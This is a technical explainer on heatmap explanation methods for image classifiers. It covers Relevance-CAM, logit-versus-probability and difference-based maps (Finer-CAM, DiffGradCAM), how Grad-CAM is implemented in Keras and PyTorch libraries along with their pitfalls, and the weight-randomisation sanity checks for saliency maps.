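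To avoid misreading the map, Imran also added artificial signals to real recordings and subtracted the heatmap of the same recording without the signal, which left only the change that the signal had caused. He then required the heat along the signal's known path to be more than 1.3 times the heat along the paths of other signals. One type of signal passed this test even though the network's score was too low for a detection, so the network had evidently responded to the signal's position.

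### Why gradients fail in the middle layers

*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) attributes Grad-CAM's poor maps at earlier layers largely to "shattered" gradients, which become noisy and discontinuous as they pass back through a deep network. The ReLU switching that makes pixel gradients noisy also affects these gradients, which pass through more ReLUs between the logit and an earlier layer.

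Lee and colleagues used a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, to compare the Grad-CAM weights of feature maps in the last two of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks, which they call layers 3 and 4. In layer 4, the three feature maps with the largest weights showed the fish. In layer 3, the weights were noisier and flatter, and even the feature map with the largest weight did not pick out the fish.

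Averaging the gradients probably makes explanations from early layers worse. An early feature map may detect edges on both a cat and a fence, and the edges' opposite effects on the "tiger cat" logit can cancel in the average.

Relevance-CAM replaces the average gradient with relevance from LRP. It propagates relevance from the output back to the chosen layer and adds it up over each feature map:

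$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y} R_k^c(x,y), \qquad L_c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k$$

The propagation uses the z⁺-rule, which on its own hardly distinguishes between classes. Lee's team therefore starts by giving the target class its logit as positive relevance and spreading an equal amount of negative relevance over all the other classes. The method takes one forward and one backward pass. Score-CAM also avoids gradients, but Lee and colleagues report that it is usually more than 500 times slower.

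The experiment tested four methods on ResNet-50 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The average drop used only the half of the pixels with the highest map values, and the IoU measured the overlap between the map and a box around the object.

| Method | Average drop, layer 2 | Average drop, layer 4 | IoU, layer 1 | IoU, layer 2 | IoU, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91% | 23.13% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
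| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15% | 22.03% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59% | 21.89% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02% | 21.53% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

All four methods use the same feature maps, so the differences at layer 2 must come from the weights, and Grad-CAM's failure there does not prove that the layer lacks useful information. But Relevance-CAM's average drop is much higher at layer 2 than at layer 4, where the choice of method hardly matters. Part of this gap may be due to the test, since a map from a fine grid can leave a picture that is hard to classify simply because it is patchy.

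Relevance-CAM helped much less on VGG-16. At the third max-pooling layer, its average drop was 72.25%, compared with 85.43% for Grad-CAM. Lee and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of VGG-16 extract little class-specific information and that those of ResNet-50 extract more. They support this with a picture of a zebra and an elephant, in which Relevance-CAM separated the animals even at layer 1. However, a filter for stripes would be enough to separate them, and stripes are not specific to zebras. In another picture, the layer 1 map highlighted both a magpie and the rod it was sitting on.

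### Combining layers and choosing them automatically

Other methods, such as LayerCAM, combine a detailed map from an early layer with a more meaningful one from a late layer. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) argues that shallow layers also contain semantic information, which becomes visible once the noise is reduced. According to Eshghi and colleagues, Poly-CAM fuses early and late layers into high-resolution maps that remain competitive in tests of faithfulness.

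How the maps are combined affects what they can show. Suppose a background cell has a value of 0.8 in a noisy early map and 0.1 in the late map. Taking the maximum keeps the noise at 0.8, while multiplying reduces it to 0.08. But multiplying also hides any evidence missing from the late map, such as a thin line. Inside the hot area, the fine detail may only follow edges in the photograph, as it can in Guided Grad-CAM. A fused map also can't easily be read as dividing up the score, because the same evidence passes through both layers and can be counted twice.

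SSG-CAM selects layers automatically, which requires more computation than picking one by hand. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as using smoothed second-order gradients to reduce saturation, and differential evolution to select and fuse the layers. Differential evolution is a search procedure that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The review lists SSG-CAM's applications as object localisation, segmentation and finding lesions in biomedical images. These tasks test localisation rather than faithfulness.

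### Logit or probability

To make synthetic class images, Simonyan and colleagues optimised the logit of a class instead of its probability. A network can raise the probability by lowering the logits of other classes, and they wanted the optimisation to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried optimising the probability, but the images were less clear. Their saliency maps use the same logit.

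The gradient of softmax shows what changes if one explains the probability instead. Differentiating the softmax probability $P_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_c} = P_c(1-P_c), \qquad \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_j} = -P_c P_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for a cell $f$ of a feature map is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial f} = P_c(1-P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f} - \sum_{j \neq c} \frac{P_j}{1-P_c}\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial f}\right)$$

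The factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$ becomes tiny when the network is confident. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, $P_c$ is about 0.99995, so the factor is about 0.00005.

This shrinkage does not alter the pattern of a single Grad-CAM map, because rescaling for display removes any common factor. But if one logit is 20 above the other, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, and $1 - P_c$ becomes zero. The shrinkage also makes methods that average gradients over several images, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, give far more weight to images on which the network is unsure. The shrinkage factor is 0.25 when the two logits are equal, about 5,500 times its value at logits of 10 and 0.

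The expression in brackets makes a more important difference. It subtracts the gradients of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities, so the map no longer explains the target class alone. One can keep this comparison without the shrinkage by explaining the log odds:

$$\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log\sum_{j \neq c} e^{S_j}$$

The gradient of the log odds equals the expression in brackets. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) makes the same comparison in LRP by starting the propagation from the softmax gradient instead of the logit.

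### Only differences decide the prediction

There is a good argument against the logit too. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{S_1}$ gives

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

Adding 5 to both logits therefore changes nothing.

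Suppose a picture has two regions, $a$ and $b$, each with a value of 1 when visible and 0 when covered, and the logits are

$$S_1 = 3a + b, \qquad S_2 = 3a$$

With both regions visible, the logits are 4 and 3 and the probability of class 1 is 0.73. Region $a$ supplies three quarters of the class 1 logit, so a logit map would highlight it. Covering $a$ leaves the probability at 0.73, but covering $b$ lowers it to 0.5. A map of the difference $S_1 - S_2$ would highlight only $b$.

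A map of one class's score and a map of the difference between two classes' scores are both correct, as are the maps for "dome" and "palace", but only the difference map shows why one class scores higher than the other. The choice between them matters most when the classes have a lot in common, as species of birds do.

### Finer-CAM: comparison with similar classes

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to classes that look alike. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM highlighted the body and gave nearly the same map for both species.

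Finer-CAM subtracts part of the logit of a similar class $d$ before computing the gradients. With Grad-CAM, this changes the weights to

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial (S_c - \gamma S_d)}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same and doesn't require a picture of the other class. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 explains the full difference. The default is 0.6, with the weights averaged over the three most similar classes.

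Suppose the body contributes 4 to the grosbeak logit and 3.6 to the grandala logit, while the wings contribute 1.6 and 0. Grad-CAM makes the body 2.5 times as hot as the wings. With $\gamma = 1$, the values are 0.4 for the body and 1.6 for the wings. With the default, they are 1.84 and 1.6, so the body is still slightly hotter. This is because

$$S_c - 0.6\,S_d = 0.4\,S_c + 0.6\,(S_c - S_d)$$

and the default is therefore a mixture of the two questions.

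The subtraction has to come before the final ReLU. If a cell is −2 for the target and −5 for the other class, the difference is 3 in favour of the target. But ReLU sets both values to 0, so subtracting the finished maps would give 0. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps also produced noisy results.

Finer-CAM was tested by masking the hottest 5% of pixels and measuring how far the target's probability fell relative to that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. On a second bird dataset, it was 0.112 with Finer-CAM and 0.101 with Grad-CAM, and the share of heat inside the box around the bird was 62.9% and 58.2% respectively. The improvement was consistent but small, and the ordinary deletion test, which follows only the target's probability, showed almost no difference. The relative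 drop also favours Finer-CAM because the method compares the same two classes. These experiments used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, so they do not show how much a CNN would benefit.

Finer-CAM's map depends on the reference class. For one bird with a yellow throat and chest, it highlighted the wing, head or back, depending on which of three similar species was the reference. On the 525 species, using the class with the second-highest score as the reference gave a relative drop of 0.198, while using the class with the fourth-highest gave 0.174, no better than ordinary Grad-CAM. Averaging over three references gives a more complete map but no longer shows which detail separates the target from each species. The method also helps little when the classifier is wrong or when no other class resembles the target.

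### DiffGradCAM: comparison with all other classes

DiffGradCAM avoids choosing a single rival by comparing the target with a summary of all the other logits:

$$\Delta_c = S_c - \beta_c, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial \Delta_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

Piland and colleagues tested three versions of $\beta_c$ for a network with $C$ classes:

$$\beta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} S_j, \qquad \beta_{\max} = \max_{j \neq c} S_j, \qquad \beta_{\text{LSE}} = \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} e^{S_j}\right)$$

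The maximum compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class. The third version, log-sum-exp, gives the most weight to the highest-scoring other classes. It differs from the log odds only by a constant, so its gradients are the same. Its map is therefore identical, apart from rounding, to a rescaled Grad-CAM map of the softmax probability.

Piland and colleagues compared these maps with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four CNNs. With maps scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference for the mean version was below 0.001 on every network. On DenseNet-121, it was 0.085 for the maximum and 0.062 for log-sum-exp. They recommend the mean version as a replacement for Grad-CAM because the two match so closely, but this also means that it adds practically nothing to the explanation on an ordinary network. The two probably match because standard training pushes the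 logits by amounts that sum to zero across the classes, so the average of their weights stays close to its starting value near zero.

The mean version is more useful if someone has tampered with the network. Adding the same term to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can add any pattern to the heatmaps, as $3a$ did in the earlier example. Subtracting the mean removes this term. Piland's team retrained each network to produce heatmaps that highlight the edges of the image and measured how much its maps changed. On ResNet-50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the mean version. On ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, the mean version changed slightly more than Grad-CAM, at 0.115 against 0.111. The team did not test networks retrained to fool DiffGradCAM.

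### Matching the map to the question

The output should follow from the question, and a user should decide on it before looking at any heatmaps.

| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| What in the picture supports this class? | The logit of the class |
| Why this class and not that particular one? | The difference between the two logits, with $\gamma = 1$ |
| What distinguishes this class from those most like it? | One difference map for each similar class |
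| What makes the network confident in this class? | The log odds |
| Could someone have manipulated the logit maps? | The logit minus the mean of the others, compared with the ordinary map |

For the second question, the reference should be the class the user has in mind, such as the diagnosis a doctor wants to rule out. If the user has no particular class in mind, the class with the second-highest score is the natural choice. A map of a difference is hard to interpret unless its caption names both classes.

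The last convolutional layer is the best starting point for all five questions. If the evidence may be narrower than one cell of that layer's grid, it makes sense to move back to the deepest layer whose grid is fine enough, and to use relevance weights there if the gradient map looks noisy. A sharper map from an earlier layer is not necessarily more faithful, so the user should then cover the highlighted area and run the network again.

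## Software libraries and how they produce the maps

Software libraries have different defaults for the layer, the output and the colours, so two libraries can produce different heatmaps from the same network and photograph. Most of these libraries work with Keras or PyTorch, two widely used Python frameworks for building neural networks.

### A Grad-CAM program step by step

fchollet (2020), in *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, gives the official Keras program for the method. (The username belongs to François Chollet, who created Keras.) It explains how Xception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, classifies a photograph of an African elephant.

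The program first loads the photograph at 299×299 pixels, Xception's input size, regardless of its original proportions. It converts the picture to an array of numbers and adds a dimension at the front, because the network takes images in batches, even when there is only one. The resulting array measures 1×299×299×3. The function `preprocess_input` then rescales the pixel values from 0 to 255 to the range used to train Xception, −1 to 1.

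After building the network, the program sets the activation of the last layer to `None`, which removes softmax. It then prints the top prediction, "African elephant", with a value of 9.86. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this value is a logit.

A Keras model normally returns only its final output, so the program defines a second model that shares the first one's layers and weights but also returns the feature maps of the layer `block14_sepconv2_act`. These 2,048 maps, each with 10×10 cells, are the last before global average pooling. For another network, the user has to look up the corresponding layer's name with `model.summary()`.

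The image then passes through this second model while a `GradientTape` records every operation. The program picks the logit of the top class, or of a class the user specifies, and uses the recording to calculate the logit's gradient with respect to every cell of the feature maps. Averaging the gradients over height and width gives one weight per feature map, and a matrix product computes the weighted sum of the maps, a single 10×10 grid. The averaging also covers the batch dimension, which would mix the gradients of different images, so the function is only suitable for one image at a time.

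The program then sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value:

$$h(x,y) = \frac{\max\big(L(x,y),\,0\big)}{\max_{u,v} L(u,v)}$$

For the overlay, it converts $h$ to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and looks up each number's colour in the `jet` colour map, which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red. It enlarges the coloured grid to the size of the original photograph, multiplies the colours by 0.4 and adds them to the photograph.

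The program colours the grid before enlarging it, so the interpolation mixes colours instead of values. Halfway between a dark blue cell and a dark red one, the overlay is purple, which does not occur in `jet`. The correct colour for a middle value is green. Enlarging the grid before colouring it avoids this error.

For a second photograph, of a dog and a cat, the top classes are "chow" with a logit of 4.61 and "Egyptian cat" with 4.38. The example makes a map for each class by passing its number. Both maps have a maximum of 1 after the division, so their colours cannot show which class scored higher.

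### keras-vis and tf-keras-vis

keras-vis is an older library with ready-made functions for these steps. In the versions of Keras it was written for, changing a layer's activation had no effect on its own, because Keras had already laid out the network's operations as a fixed graph. Removing softmax therefore takes three steps:

```python
i = utils.find_layer_idx(model, "predictions")
model.layers[i].activation = activations.linear
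model = utils.apply_modifications(model)
```

The first line finds the position of the output layer from its name. The second replaces softmax with a linear activation, which leaves the logits unchanged, and the third rebuilds the graph. According to keras-vis, `apply_modifications` returns a new model without altering the original. A user who forgets to store the result will still get maps that explain the softmax probabilities instead of the logits.

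In keras-vis, `visualize_saliency` makes gradient maps and `visualize_cam` makes Grad-CAM maps. Both take the output layer, the image and the class number (`filter_indices`). For Grad-CAM, `penultimate_layer_idx` sets the layer that supplies the feature maps. keras-vis' *What is a Class Activation Map?* warns that the method works well only if this layer is close to the output.

The argument `backprop_modifier` changes the backward pass. Setting it to `'guided'` gives guided backpropagation, and `'relu'` gives the deconvolutional network's rule. Another argument, `grad_modifier`, changes the finished gradients, for example by reversing their sign. Its `'small_values'` option replaces each gradient $g$ with $|1/g|$. keras-vis' *What is Saliency?* recommends this option for seeing what kept an output, such as a steering angle, at its current value. This is poor advice, since a pixel that the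 network ignores also has a gradient near zero and would stand out most.

tf-keras-vis is derived from keras-vis and works with TensorFlow 2, but code written for one does not run with the other. The user passes changes to the network as "modifiers" when creating the visualisation. `ReplaceToLinear` removes softmax, `ExtractIntermediateLayer` turns an inner layer into the output, and `GuidedBackpropagation` changes the backward pass. tf-keras-vis' *Model Modifiers* attaches a warning to the last of these and links to two critiques of guided backpropagation as an explanation. Ecosyste.ms' *tf-keras-vis*, a page with the project's documentation, also lists known problems. Grad-CAM may fail if one model contains another, for instance, and the library does not support networks that put the channels before height and width.

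### Automatic choice of layer

ELI5, a general library for explaining predictions, can make a Grad-CAM map from a Keras model with a single call to `show_prediction`. If the user does not name a layer, ELI5 searches backwards from the output for the first layer whose output has as many dimensions as the input. A colour image input has four: batch, height, width and channels. Fully connected layers and global average pooling return only two, so the search skips them. ELI5 does not check whether the layer it chooses is convolutional or whether the layer's grid is fine enough.

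The three Keras libraries do not all use the same layer. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has a 14×14 grid, and the max-pooling layer after it has a 7×7 grid. keras-vis accepts either type of layer, so it takes the pooling layer, as does ELI5. tf-keras-vis selects only a convolutional layer (*Source code for tf_keras_vis.utils.model_modifiers*), so its map has four times as many cells.

They also differ on MobileNetV2, a small CNN, where normalisation and ReLU follow the last convolution as separate layers. ELI5 takes the feature maps after ReLU, while tf-keras-vis takes them straight from the convolution, when they can still contain negative numbers. In a residual network, the last convolution also comes before the block adds its skip connection, so a map made from that convolution leaves out what the skip connection carries. Naming the layer is safer than accepting the default, and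 anyone publishing a heatmap should state which layer it came from.

### Hooks in PyTorch

PyTorch users do not need to build a second model to get at the feature maps. They can attach a hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever data passes through a given layer. A forward hook receives the layer's input and output on the way to the class scores. A hook on the output itself receives the gradient on the way back. With one of each, Grad-CAM takes only a few lines:

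```python
stored = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    stored["maps"] = output.detach().clone()
    output.register_hook(lambda g: stored.update(grads=g))

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(save)
scores = model(image)
scores[0, 281].backward()

weights = stored["grads"].mean(dim=(2, 3), keepdim=True)
heatmap = (weights * stored["maps"]).sum(dim=1).relu()
handle.remove()
```

ImageNet's class 281 is "tabby cat". PyTorch puts the channels before height and width, so the code averages over dimensions 2 and 3. `detach` separates the stored feature maps from the gradient calculation, and `clone` copies them so that later operations cannot overwrite them. A notebook on nbviewer stores the feature maps for class activation mapping in the same way. The last line removes the hook, which would otherwise run on every later image.

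### pytorch-grad-cam, TorchCAM and Captum

pytorch-grad-cam has the widest choice of class activation maps. PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, its page on the Python Package Index, lists 19 methods, including most of the variants covered earlier and Finer-CAM. The user supplies a list of `target_layers`, such as `model.layer4[-1]` for ResNet-50, and a list of `targets`. A target is a function that picks one number from the network's output. `ClassifierOutputTarget(281)` returns the score for tabby cats, and a user can write a target that returns the difference between two logits. If there is no target, pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* explains, the library uses the highest-scoring class of each image. A target has no effect on Eigen-CAM, which doesn't distinguish between classes.

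If the user lists several layers, the library combines their maps. A copy of the code on Hugging Face sets negative values to zero, rescales each layer's map, averages the maps and rescales the result. A layer with almost no evidence for the class therefore counts as much as one with a lot.

The library also offers two kinds of smoothing. `aug_smooth` averages over flipped, brightened and darkened copies of the image, which takes six times as long, and `eigen_smooth` keeps only the strongest pattern in the weighted feature maps. According to the library's PyPI page, both make maps look nicer and fit objects better, but a smoothed map may be less faithful than the original.

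TorchCAM covers fewer methods but needs less setup. By default it uses the last convolutional layer whose output is still a grid. The user runs the network as usual and passes the class number and the scores to the library, which makes the map. The *torchcam* page on Ecosyste.ms lists running times for ResNet-18 on a laptop, not counting the first forward pass.

| Method | Graphics processor | Ordinary processor |
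|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 0.11 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 3.71 ms | 40.66 ms |
| LayerCAM | 3.65 ms | 40.91 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.21 ms | 41.61 ms |
| Score-CAM | 304.74 ms | 6,796.89 ms |

Score-CAM took 82 times as long as Grad-CAM on the GPU and 167 times as long on the CPU, but a third of a second is still short enough for explaining a few images.

The Grad-CAM++ code in TorchCAM's online documentation appears to contain a mistake. The method should divide each squared gradient by the denominator in the Grad-CAM++ formula. The code selects the cells with non-zero gradients, which in PyTorch creates a copy, and carries out the division on the copy. It then continues with the undivided numbers, so the weight of a feature map becomes

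$$m_k = \sum_{x,y} \text{ReLU}\big(g_k(x,y)\big)^3$$

In the earlier example with two feature maps, this gives the top left cell a value of 4 and the bottom cells 0.5, where Grad-CAM++ should give 0.67 and 0.5. The related method Smooth Grad-CAM++, in the same file, does the division correctly. A user could not spot such a mistake by looking at the heatmap, so it is worth testing a library on a small example with a known answer.

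Captum covers many kinds of explanation besides class activation maps, and its *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts them into methods for input features, layers and single neurons. Its Grad-CAM function, `LayerGradCam`, takes a model and a layer, then an image and a `target` class. It returns the coarse grid, and a separate function, `interpolate`, enlarges it.

Unlike the original Grad-CAM method, Captum does not apply the final ReLU unless the user sets `relu_attributions=True`. The default keeps evidence against the class, so a Captum map and a pytorch-grad-cam map of the same layer can look different even though both are computed correctly.

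### Adapting the maps to transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a token. It has no feature maps, but a program can rearrange the tokens into a grid. In the example in pytorch-grad-cam's PyPI documentation, a layer returns 197 tokens of 192 numbers each. The first is the class token, which does not belong to any patch and collects information for the classification. The other 196 form a 14×14 grid with 192 channels.

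For a vision transformer, the user passes pytorch-grad-cam a function, `reshape_transform`, that drops the class token, arranges the remaining tokens in a grid and moves the channels to the position they have in a CNN. The library applies this function to both the activations and the gradients, and Grad-CAM then works as usual. The class token comes first, and dropping the last token instead would shift the whole map one patch to the right without causing an error. Swin, another transformer, has no class token, and the documentation's example reshapes its 49 tokens into a 7×7 grid.

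The last layer is the wrong choice for a transformer with a class token. According to the project's documentation on GitHub, the classification uses only the class token after the final attention block, where tokens exchange information. The patch tokens that leave this block cannot affect the score, so their gradients and the resulting map are exactly zero. The documentation recommends `model.blocks[-1].norm1`, which comes just before that exchange.

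These maps also rest on a less reliable assumption than those for CNNs. A convolution combines only neighbouring cells, but attention can move information between any two patches. By the last block, the token for a patch of sky may contain information about a bird elsewhere in the picture, so heat on the sky does not necessarily mean the network used the sky.

### Libraries for propagation rules

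Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer, which takes more programming than Grad-CAM. The iNNvestigate library provides the common rules for Keras. The user chooses a method by name, for example `lrp.epsilon`, creates an analyser for the network and gives it an image. The same interface offers gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, so the methods are easy to compare on one image. The library also has a function for removing the network's softmax before the analysis.

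Zennit does this for PyTorch. It uses hooks to replace the gradient calculation at each layer with a propagation rule. A "composite" assigns rules to types of layer, such as the ε-rule to fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule to convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that maps from such combinations may hardly depend on the class, so a ready-made composite does not suit every question.

Batch normalisation requires special treatment. It subtracts a stored mean $\mu$ from the output of a convolution, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. Zennit can merge these steps into the convolution:

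$$\gamma\,\frac{w^{T}x + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w\right)^{T}x + \left(\gamma\,\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right)$$

The right-hand side is a convolution with new weights and a new bias, and the network's output stays the same. The relevance map can still change, because LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. A paper that uses LRP should therefore report both the rules and whether these layers were merged.

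### Comparing the libraries

The libraries for class activation maps differ most in how well their developers maintain them. keras-vis is effectively abandoned. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its last change in February 2022 and 116 open issues. TorchCAM's latest release, 0.4.0, dates from 2023, and bots proposed 89 of the 97 code changes submitted to it in the year covered by the index. pytorch-grad-cam has added methods in 2026, and its documentation cites a paper from May of that year. Captum's developers have recently concentrated on language models, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

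| Library | Framework | Methods | Layer | Output to explain | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keras-vis | Older versions of Keras | Gradient maps, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM | Nearest convolutional or pooling layer, or `penultimate_layer_idx` | `filter_indices` | Last change in 2022 |
| tf-keras-vis | Keras with TensorFlow 2 | Gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM | Last convolutional layer, or `penultimate_layer` | `CategoricalScore` | Last release in 2024, small changes until March 2025 |
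| ELI5 | Keras | Grad-CAM | Last layer with a grid, or `layer` | `targets`, one class at a time | Tested with Keras 3.9 |
| pytorch-grad-cam | PyTorch | 19 methods, mostly class activation maps | `target_layers`, no default | `targets`, any function of the output | Active in 2026 |
| TorchCAM | PyTorch | Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and variants, Score-CAM | Last convolutional layer with a grid, or `target_layer` | `class_idx` | Last release in 2023, mostly automatic updates since |
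| Captum | PyTorch | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and others | `layer`, no default | `target` | Active, mainly for language models |

For a new project in PyTorch, pytorch-grad-cam is the best starting point for class activation maps and Captum for pixel contributions. Keras users who need only Grad-CAM can adapt the official example, which is short enough to check line by line. Some of the libraries also include tests of the maps, and Quantus is a separate toolkit for testing them.

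### Wrong preprocessing and leftover softmax

A network will score any array of the right shape, even if its values are in the wrong range. TorchCAM's example for ResNet-18 divides pixel values by 255, then subtracts each colour's mean and divides by that colour's standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a white pixel's red value becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ 2.25. Without the division by 255, it would be about 1,111. The program would still produce a class and a heatmap, but both would be based on an input unlike any in the network's training data.

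Even official examples can omit the preprocessing a network needs. Keras provides preprocessing for VGG-16 that reverses the order of the colour channels and subtracts their averages, but the keras-vis notebook *Attention on VGGNet (Saliency and grad-CAM)*, hosted on notebook.community, passes photographs to the network without it. The notebook describes plain gradients as very noisy and guided backpropagation as better, but some of the noise may come from the unsuitable input.

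A PyTorch network also has to be in evaluation mode, which TorchCAM's examples set with `.eval()`. In training mode, dropout layers switch off random units, so each run can give a different map, and batch normalisation uses the averages of the current images instead of the stored ones.

Whether the model's output includes softmax depends on the model as well as the library. The classifiers in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, return logits, while those supplied with Keras normally return probabilities. In ELI5's tutorial *Explaining Keras image classifier predictions with Grad-CAM*, softmax stays in place unless the user removes it. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the tutorial reports only slight differences between the maps made with and without softmax, but the two maps measure different things and may differ more on other pictures. The tutorial then compares MobileNetV2 without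 softmax to a second network with it, so any difference between those maps could come from either the network or the softmax.

The simplest check is to add up the outputs for all classes. If the total is 1 for several images, softmax is almost certainly still in place.

### ReLUs that a library cannot find

Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT change the backward pass at every ReLU, so the library must find them all. PyTorch offers ReLU both as a layer, `torch.nn.ReLU`, and as a function, but Captum attaches its hooks only to the layers. Captum's *Guided GradCAM* warns that the library does not override the gradients properly if a network uses the function. The result labelled "guided backpropagation" is then partly or entirely a plain gradient map.

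tf-keras-vis has the opposite limitation. Its modifier changes ReLUs that belong to another layer, such as a convolution with ReLU as its activation. MobileNetV2 has its ReLUs in separate layers, so the modifier should leave them untouched.

Reusing one ReLU layer throughout a network causes problems for some methods. The guided rule should be unaffected because it uses only the signal arriving at that moment. DeepLIFT also needs each ReLU's inputs and outputs from the forward pass, and if the network uses the same layer twice, the second set of values can overwrite the first.

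An in-place ReLU saves memory by writing its result over its input. If a hook has stored a reference to a convolution's output instead of a copy, the ReLU that follows changes the stored values too. The user then has feature maps from after the ReLU instead of before it, without realizing it. The `clone` in the code above prevents this.

In-place operations can also stop a program. In *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user reports that a standard ResNet50 now causes an error where it used to cause only a warning. An error is preferable because the user at least learns of the problem. TorchCAM avoids the problem by hooking a layer's output instead of its backward pass.

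### Rescaling and colours

Dividing a map by its maximum sets its highest cell to 1, however weak the evidence is. Suppose a map for one class has cells of 8, 2, 0 and 0, and a map for another has cells of 0.00008, 0.00002, 0 and 0. After rescaling, both maps are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and their overlays are identical.

Other programs stretch the map between its smallest and largest values, as the `normalize` function in tf-keras-vis' *Source code for tf_keras_vis.utils* does:

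$$h(x,y) = \frac{L(x,y) - \min L}{\max L - \min L + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This formula can also exaggerate differences within a strong map. Cells of 10, 10, 10 and 10.1 become approximately 0, 0, 0 and 1, so evidence spread almost evenly over the picture appears to come from one corner.

Captum warns the user if it rescales a map by dividing by a number below 0.00001. An earlier version did not rescale such maps. A Captum contributor explained in 2020 that doing so could magnify noise or rounding errors into misleading patterns. The threshold catches only extreme cases and does not adjust for the map's units. It is more informative to print the largest raw value and the class score beside each heatmap, and to use one scale for all maps that readers are meant to compare.

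An empty map does not prove that there is no evidence. One reply in *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum discussion about a map of zeros, suggests that the output may be saturated and its gradients mostly negative, in which case the final ReLU removes everything. Looking at the activations and gradients separately would show whether this has happened.

The choice of colour map should depend on whether the values include negatives. `jet` shows zero as dark blue, which tints even the parts of the photograph where the map is zero, and its bright yellow and cyan bands can look like boundaries in the data. For maps with negative values, Zennit's *Visualizing Results* describes a scale from blue through white to red. If the limits are symmetric around zero, white marks zero, blue marks evidence against the class, and red marks evidence for it. Maps without negative values can use a scale from white to red.

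Some libraries let the user choose how to enlarge the grid. ELI5's default filter blends the 7×7 cells of its MobileNetV2 map into smooth shapes, while `Image.BOX` shows them as 49 separate squares.

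## Whether a map depends on the trained model

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where the brightness changes sharply. It needs no training data and no classifier, but its output can look very much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on photographs, using Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants looked most like the edge detector's output. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may take it as the reason for the label "bird", although an edge detector would draw the same outline whatever the classifier.

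Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests. Both destroy what a network has learned and check whether its heatmaps change.

### Randomising the weights

The first test compares heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from the same network after some or all of its weights have been replaced with random numbers. The cascading version starts at the layer that produces the logits and randomises each layer in turn, moving down until no trained weights remain, which took 17 steps on Inception v3. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. The team also tested a small CNN and a fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small images of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

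They used four measures of similarity. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One version kept the signs of the values and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in them. All four were close to zero for gradient maps compared with random noise, so values clearly above zero indicate a real resemblance.

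Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo's team counts both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. The team also examined an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided backpropagation maps looked virtually the same before and after randomisation. This fits Nie and colleagues' theory that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the image.

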